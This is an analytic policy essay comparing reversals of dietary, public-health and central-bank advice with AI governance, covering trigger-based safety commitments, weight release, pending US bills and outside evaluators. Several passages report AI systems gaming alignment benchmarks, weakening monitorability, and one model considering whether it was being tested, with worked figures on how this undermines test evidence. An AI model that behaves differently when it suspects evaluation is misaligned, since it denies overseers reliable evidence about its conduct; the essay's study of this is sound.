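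In their second study, with 1,399 Americans, people reminded of changes in advice rated the trustworthiness of health authorities at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 among people reminded of consistency. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the loss of trust that Schneider and colleagues found when they showed people a low evidence grade. Intentions to get vaccinated were also slightly lower after reminders of change, though the first study had found no such effect. Every group received a reminder, so some of the difference in trust may come from reminders of consistency raising it.

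A British experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a reversal. Doctors had long told patients to finish every course of antibiotics, but in 2017 some experts argued that this advice lacked evidence. Lyons, Merola and Reifler, in *Shifting medical guidelines*, gave 1,263 people either the usual message or a new one telling them to stop when they felt better. Both groups also read that experts disagreed. The new message moved recipients' intentions towards stopping early by 19% of the scale and didn't change how credible they found doctors and medical researchers, but it made recipients less willing to follow other medical guidelines, by 6% of the scale.

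A person can therefore keep trusting the experts and still take their next instruction less seriously. The drop is about a third of a point on the original seven-point scale, close to the loss of trust that Gretton and colleagues found. Participants in both experiments answered questions right after reading the messages, so neither result shows whether the effect lasted.

### The peanut reversal

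Advice about peanuts changed more completely than most dietary advice. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergies eat no peanuts until age three, according to EBSCO's *Consumption of Peanut Products During Infancy*. Reported peanut allergy among American children rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The Academy withdrew the recommendation in 2008 because it found too little evidence that avoidance helped. The same year, a comparison of Jewish children found that peanut allergy was about ten times as common in Britain, where babies rarely ate peanuts, as in Israel, where many did.

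The Learning Early About Peanut (LEAP) trial then tested the old advice. *Randomized trial of peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy* (2015) describes how researchers assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut or avoid it until the age of five. Overall, 17% of the children who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 3% of those in the other group, according to the LEAP Study website. 52 in 52's *LEAP* gives the results separately for infants who did and didn't already react to peanut on a skin test:

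| | Allergic after avoiding peanut | Allergic after eating peanut | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction at the start | 13.7% | 1.9% | 86% |
| Some reaction at the start | 35.3% | 10.6% | 70% |

Among infants with no reaction at the start, feeding them peanut prevented one allergy for every eight or nine infants. The old recommendation probably caused allergies in some of the children it was meant to protect.

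In 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases advised parents of the highest-risk infants to introduce peanut at four to six months, after an allergy test if necessary. American families adopted the advice slowly. In a survey of paediatricians published in 2020, 93% knew of the guidelines but only 29% said they followed them fully. In a survey of parents in 2021, 13% had heard of them. Australia issued similar advice in 2016, and families there adopted it much faster. The share of Melbourne infants who ate peanut before their first birthday rose from 28% in 2007–2011 to 89% in 2018–2019.

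Allergy rates have fallen less than the trial might suggest, partly because most babies are not at high risk. In Melbourne the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In October 2025, researchers led from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that diagnosed peanut allergy in young American children had fallen 43%, from 0.79% before the new guidance to 0.45% after the 2017 guidelines. They compared children born in different years and didn't know what each family had fed its child, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

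Researchers do not seem to have measured parents' trust before and after the reversal. The view that it did little damage to trust is based mainly on what parents did. Nearly nine in ten Melbourne families gave their babies a food that doctors had recently treated as dangerous, which they would hardly have done if the change had made them stop listening to official advice.

Several features of the case may have helped. The Academy dropped the old advice years before experts recommended the opposite, and a large trial gave doctors a simple reason for the new advice. No political party had a position on peanuts. Parents heard the new advice from their own doctor, and most had never followed the old advice because their children were not yet born. By contrast, adults hear advice about fat, eggs and salt throughout their lives. In British focus groups on dietary protein, reported in *Why would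 I need more?*, older people said that changing guidelines had made them mistrust researchers and official bodies. One woman of 75 described being told that a food is good, and then "a year later, this is going to kill you".

The direction of the change may matter too. Gretton and colleagues tested only changes towards more caution, but they suggest that people might forgive officials who start cautiously and relax their advice later. Avoiding peanuts sounded cautious but turned out to be harmful.

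The reversal of the peanut advice left some resentment. Marty Makary, a surgeon who became head of the FDA in 2025, used the advice in *Blind Spots* (2024) as a leading example of medical groupthink.

### The fall in trust in the CDC

*One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a poll of 2,205 adults in March and April 2026 and compares the results with a similar poll a year earlier. The table shows the percentage who trusted health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

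| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

In the same poll, 60% supported the recent changes to the food pyramid and the Dietary Guidelines. The poll can't support the claim that reversing vaccine advice destroyed trust, or the claim that reversing food advice was popular.

The CDC's advice was only one of several things that changed that year. Mogensen (2026), in *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds*, lists the dismissal of vaccine scientists, the departure of senior leaders and reduced cooperation with the World Health Organization. Democrats and Republicans had lived through the same reversals, yet trust fell by 58 points among Democrats and rose by 4 among Republicans. This pattern fits a reaction to who was running the agency and what they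 were doing, since a dislike of changing advice alone should have lowered trust in both groups. Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66%, though the new federal leaders did not run them.

The question about food measured support for specific recommendations, not trust in the CDC, which does not issue the Dietary Guidelines. A person can also like a recommendation without trusting the department that made it. Support was highest, at 90%, for avoiding or sharply limiting sugar and highly processed food. That advice was hardly a reversal, since earlier editions had also told people to limit sugar. Support was 62% for eating more beef and whole milk, which departed much further from earlier advice. The gap might reflect dislike of reversals, but it could equally reflect people's opinions of the foods themselves.

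Earlier polls by Harvard and its partners show that trust in the CDC can survive a reversal. Trust was 78% in November 2023. In March 2024 the agency dropped its advice that people with COVID-19 isolate for five days, and a year later trust was 77%. But the polls began in 2022, after the most disputed changes to mask and testing advice, so they could have missed an earlier loss of trust.

Falling trust is easily blamed on reversals of advice, as coverage of a 2020 poll shows. Quartz linked falling trust in the CDC to the agency's changes of position, citing a Kaiser Family Foundation poll in which 67% trusted the CDC's information, down 16 points from April. Its main example was the CDC's decision to recommend testing again for people without symptoms who had been near an infected person, but the poll had ended two weeks before that decision. In the same poll, 42% thought the agency paid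 too much attention to politics.

Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that the pandemic continued a long divergence between the parties instead of causing a general collapse in trust, with both trust and distrust increasing. A national average can hide this divergence, because it stays the same if trust rises by 20 points in one party and falls by 20 in another of equal size.

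### Central banks after the inflation surge

Central banks are a useful comparison because nearly everyone felt the results of their error. Gallup asks Americans each April how much confidence they have in the Fed chairman to do the right thing for the economy. The share with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Jerome Powell fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2023, the lowest Gallup had recorded for any chairman. It was still 37% in 2025.

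The Bank of England asks people every quarter whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In May 2022, dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied ones for the first time since the survey began in 1999. The gap reached 21 points in August 2023 and narrowed as inflation fell further.

The timing suggests that the change of message was not the main cause. The Fed stopped calling inflation "transitory" in November 2021, but confidence in Powell was lowest seventeen months later. In both countries the low point came after inflation had fallen well below its peak, when interest rates were near their highest. People were then facing both higher prices and higher borrowing costs. They may have blamed central banks for the original mistake, the higher interest rates or both, and a survey question about confidence or satisfaction can't distinguish between these.

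Experiments can better separate the effect of forecast errors on trust from the effects of political disputes and painful rises in mortgage payments. Michael McMahon and Ryan Rholes (2023) found that people gave less weight to a central bank's inflation forecast after seeing that its recent forecasts had been poor. This finding may overstate the damage outside the laboratory, where few households follow forecasts closely. Long-term inflation expectations in the United States stayed close to 2% while confidence in Fed Chair Jerome Powell was falling, so people could be unhappy with the Fed and still expect it to bring inflation down.

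### Whether it helps to announce what would change the advice

Communication experts often tell officials to warn people that advice may change. Gretton and colleagues tested such a warning in their second study. Before the reminders about pandemic advice, half the participants read a 98-word message explaining that evidence improves over time and that good advice must change with it. The table shows how participants then rated health authorities out of seven.

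| | Trustworthiness without warning | Trustworthiness with warning | Expertise without warning | Expertise with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminded that advice stayed the same | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.30 | 5.01 |
| Reminded that advice changed | 4.80 | 5.08 | 4.91 | 5.09 |

The warning removed the penalty for changing advice, but it made authorities seem less expert when their advice had stayed the same. The decision to warn therefore has the same form as the ministry's choice of cooking fat. An unnecessary warning lowers perceived expertise by 0.29 points and a useful one raises it by 0.18, so an agency that cares about perceived expertise should warn only if the chance of a reversal is above 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.18), or about 62%. For trustworthiness the threshold is about 40%. These differences are small and uncertain, so the exact thresholds matter less than the finding that a warning can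 lower an agency's ratings. The warning also came from researchers, and people might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from an official.

Other tests of general warnings are less clear. In the antibiotics experiment, a caveat that medical evidence may change had no effect, but Gretton and Mastroianni point out that the reversal had not damaged credibility to begin with. *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023) tested three explanations of how science works on 1,604 Americans. People who read one before seeing conflicting health news were less inclined to argue against the science. Every group saw conflicting news, so the explanations may have improved people's opinion of science in general rather than protecting it from the effects of that news.

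There is better evidence for expressing doubt about a particular finding. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had 800 people read a fictitious official statement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, and then told them that new data showed a link. Trust fell less if the original statement had admitted uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little initial harm to trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when officials express doubt repeatedly over time, as a dietary committee or central bank must.

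Some experts want officials to name in advance the evidence that would change their advice. Wei and Ren (2026) recommend this for health crises in *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, but they do not test it, and no experiment appears to have done so. The idea is plausible because a reversal looks less like an excuse when it follows a published condition. In August 2021, Powell listed signs that would change the Fed's view of inflation, but nobody can observe how much public confidence he would have lost without the list.

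The Bank of England's experience shows the danger of people reading more into official guidance than it promises. In August 2013 the Bank said that it would not consider raising Bank Rate until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Many people took the threshold as a forecast of when borrowing would become more expensive, although the Bank had promised only to consider raising rates at that point. Unemployment fell almost to 7% within months, and in February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance because it thought the economy still had spare capacity. That June, after further mixed signals about when rates would rise, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

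## What the two cases offer AI policy, and where they stop applying

A leading proposal for governing AI is to state in advance what evidence would change a policy, as the Bank of England tried to do with its 7% unemployment threshold. Governments have to decide how far to restrict the most powerful AI systems while researchers still disagree about how dangerous those systems are. Dietary officials and central bankers have long made decisions like this, but their methods rely on discovering their mistakes and correcting them.

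### What alignment researchers dispute

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how likely a misaligned system is to do catastrophic harm, whether current tests would detect misalignment, and how much warning people would have. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and warns that training may simply teach models to game alignment benchmarks. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make a misbehaving AI agent easier to catch are weakening, some faster than they expected. Views on warning time range from months to decades. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards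 Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without human researchers, and that the results would probably be disastrous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard an AI takeover as speculative.

### Acting on limited evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the policy problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. These are the two errors in the school ministry's table, but nobody has credible numbers for the losses or the probability.

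In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should be based on evidence and should also help produce it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal retaliation.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell support most of these measures but distrust "evidence-based policy" as a slogan. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want the first rules to make companies disclose information, and list 15 such goals, including incident reporting and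 whistleblower protection. The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for proof, but not that the present evidence on AI is strong enough to justify tighter restrictions, because researchers could count deaths among smokers by 1965 and have no such data for an AI takeover.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, instead of restricting who can build or hold powerful models. They argue that such restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. This is close to what economists mean by robust policy.

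Resilience works best if harm arrives slowly enough for people to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, because businesses and hospitals take years to adopt a technology after it becomes capable. That reasoning is weaker for AI used to develop more AI, since the developer can adopt its own model on the day training ends.

### Commitments with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a compromise in which a company or government specifies a dangerous capability and the protections it would require. If a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to secure it against theft and misuse, and delay deployment or further development if those protections weren't ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. *Toward a Federal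 Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points to signs of an emerging consensus on a related idea, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The weak point is deciding whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an early warning threshold for risks from automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

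Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A commitment that took effect at exactly two would therefore depend on a difference much smaller than the error in measuring it.

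A trigger can also fail because its conditions are too narrow. The Fed's committee wrote the conditions in its September 2020 promise only for low inflation. An AI commitment that lists biological weapons and cyberattacks could likewise leave out a danger that its drafters did not think of.

### Feedback and reversal in the three fields

| | Diet | Money | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback lag | Weeks for blood pressure, decades for heart disease | A day for bond yields, a year or two for inflation | Days for test results, unknown for a fault that appears only in rare situations |
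| Reversibility | People can change the next meal but not undo all the damage to their arteries | A committee can reverse a rate but not a bankruptcy | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall released weights |
| Worst case | Many thousands of extra deaths a year | A depression or lasting high inflation | Disputed, with some researchers including human extinction |
| Are trials possible? | Yes, but they are slow and participants abandon their diets | Not on a whole economy | Yes for a model's behaviour, no for a global catastrophe |
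| Does the thing regulated react to the rule? | Companies change recipes and people substitute other foods | Firms and workers change what they expect | Companies adapt, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test |

A central bank can usually detect and correct a wrong interest rate within a year or two. Dietary officials may wait decades for evidence about disease, but a school can still change next month's menu.

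A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't control the copies. Users can remove many of the safeguards by training the model further, and if the company later finds a fault, it can't force anyone to install a safer version. But publication also lets outside researchers study the model and keeps users from depending on one supplier.

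The leading companies run most of their strongest models on their own computers, so they can change or withdraw them, much as a central bank changes its rate. That protection fails if someone steals the weights, or if a model does irreversible damage before anyone notices. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that AI systems do not always behave as intended. Such incidents are valuable feedback, but a series of minor ones doesn't reveal how a more capable system would behave.

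### The value of keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) asked how a planner should decide whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Claude Henry independently published a similar analysis the same year. Building destroys the wilderness, so later information about its value can change the decision only if the planner waits. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out this advantage of waiting, which economists call option value, or more precisely quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

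The same calculation applies to releasing a model's weights. In this invented example, there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and a 20% chance that criminals will find a dangerous use for it in the second year. Release brings a benefit of 10 in the first year either way. In the second year, it brings a benefit of 30 if the model is safe or a loss of 100 if it is dangerous.

| Decision | Total if safe (80%) | Total if dangerous (20%) | Average |
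|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 | −90 | 14 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing and release | 30 | −100 | 4 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth and release only if safe | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Release now, learn the truth and recall if dangerous | 40 | 10 | 34 |

The company should wait for the answer, because waiting is worth 24, more than releasing now. If it compared releasing now only with never releasing, which is worth zero, it would release. The quasi-option value is the 20 that being able to use the answer adds to the value of waiting. If the company could recall the model, it should release at once.

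If a year of research has a probability *q* of revealing the truth, waiting is worth 4 + 20*q*, which exceeds the 14 from releasing now only if *q* is above 50%. A pause in which nobody improves the tests therefore has little value in this example. Poor tests shouldn't reassure the company either, because they leave its original guess about the danger unchanged. If that guess were above about 31% instead of 20%, releasing now would be worse than never releasing.

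The benefits lost during a delay also cannot be recovered. If the first-year benefit were above 20, perhaps because the model helped researchers find treatments for dying patients, the company should release it now, even though waiting would reveal the truth.

Regulation can be the irreversible step instead. Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing law that would be very hard to repeal. In the first year, the law brings a benefit of 10 by preventing accidents. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that it suits the technology and brings a benefit of 30. Otherwise it causes harm of 100, because it has protected the largest companies from competition and stopped useful research. The numbers are the same as before, but the law is now the step that is hard to reverse, so the legislature should wait. If the law expired after a year unless renewed, the legislature should pass it now.

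Charles Kolstad found the same tension in climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which favours cutting emissions early, but money spent on equipment to cut them is hard to recover, which favours waiting. The argument from option value favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo, provided that useful information is coming and the stakes are similar. It can therefore support caution about technology or caution about government.

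Releasing a model's weights is usually harder to reverse than restricting them by law, because Congress can repeal a law but no authority can delete every copy of a file. Bad rules can still last a long time. The 30% limit on fat from 1977 stayed in American dietary advice until 2005. The argument for delay is weaker for a model that a company can withdraw, and a limited release may be the best way to learn. Requiring proof of safety before release would shift the burden of proof, as Hegsted did in 1977, and supporters of that requirement would likewise have to count the harm done by the alternative.

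### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) were before Congress on December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

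Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). At that rate, 18 months brings as much progress as three years did at the earlier pace, with a range of about two to four and a half years.

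The bills are far from becoming law. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three. Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but he has not formally joined the revised version. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A new Congress meets in January, and members must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

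### When the test disturbs the result

A regulator that blocks dangerous models needs a test that identifies them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean the model concluded that it was, and the figure doesn't show that it behaved better as a result. But if it did behave better, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

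Test results can be much weaker evidence if a model behaves well whenever it considers that it may be in a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If every run is informative, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are informative. Testers can then be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time, and even this assumes that those 40 runs are typical of real use.

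Central banks also set policy using quantities they can't observe, but estimating r* doesn't change it. A closer parallel to AI testing is Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may produce a safe model or one that is good at recognising the test.

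Orphanides and Williams proposed setting interest rates in response to changes instead of levels. The same approach can fail in AI policy because the measurement error may grow from one model to the next. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never otherwise. If the first is unsuspecting in 60% of test runs and the second in 20%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 3% to 1%. A regulator who watched only the trend would relax the rules even though the models hadn't improved.

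Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use. Companies can also monitor models at work, where misbehaviour matters whether or not the model suspects a test. AISI describes the usual method, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues doubt that these signals will stay reliable. Until researchers know how much suspicion changes behaviour, a clean result should raise confidence in a model by less than the score alone would justify, though a bad result is still informative.

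### Reviews, votes, scenarios and simple rules

A five-year review like that of the Dietary Guidelines would be too slow for AI. In May 2026 AISI described how oversight was likely to weaken, and by December it had found that some of the changes were arriving sooner than expected. The FOMC, which makes decisions often and reviews its strategy occasionally, is a better model, since the Fed corrected its inflation error at ordinary meetings. An AI regulator could revise its tests every few months and after each serious incident, and set expiry dates for its rules so that outdated ones don't stay in force by default. A schedule alone won't protect the scientific review from politics, as the latest Dietary Guidelines showed.

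The practice of publishing dissent would transfer more easily to AI policy. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic judged that its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as before. If METR published a vote count and a paragraph from each person, as the MPC does, readers could see whether the others read the data differently or wanted stronger proof. The count would be less informative if the evaluators did not judge independently. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

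Drafters can use scenarios to test a rule before anyone needs it. Suppose a dangerous system appears inside a company six months after the SAFE AI Act passes, and the company uses it for research without releasing it. The government could issue an emergency order, but most of the Act's testing regime would not yet exist. A law that required approval only before public release would not apply. Drafters can find these gaps without knowing how likely the scenario is, but they would need probabilities to decide how much to spend on closing them. The Bank of England's April scenarios showed how hard such probabilities are to obtain.

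The counterpart of a robust rule in AI policy is a measure that makes sense under several views of AI. Casper and colleagues have different expectations of AI from Narayanan and Kapoor, but they all support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. However, Levin and colleagues called a rule robust after running it in several models of the economy and measuring the losses. AI policy has no comparable models, so calling a measure robust is still a judgment. Measures that everyone accepts may also be too weak if the pessimists are right. A pure worst-case policy would be based entirely on the extinction scenario, however improbable it was. Brainard's advice to act less under uncertainty doesn't help either, because "less" could mean fewer releases or less regulation.

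### Resident examiners

AI policy has borrowed most directly from bank supervision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access to its information much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The company can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

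These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

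Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential too, so the main difference from banking is legal power. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, but it can't make Anthropic act, and Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Legal power doesn't guarantee that problems are fixed, though. The Fed's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

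Who pays the evaluator also matters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be much more like bank examiners, because their findings could lead the Commerce Secretary to block a model. The government would need enough skilled evaluators to keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different framework, makes this point about the government's existing AI testing centre. It adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, using government assessors could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry.

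For now, the arrangements depend mainly on companies' promises and White House pressure. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding and independence. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.
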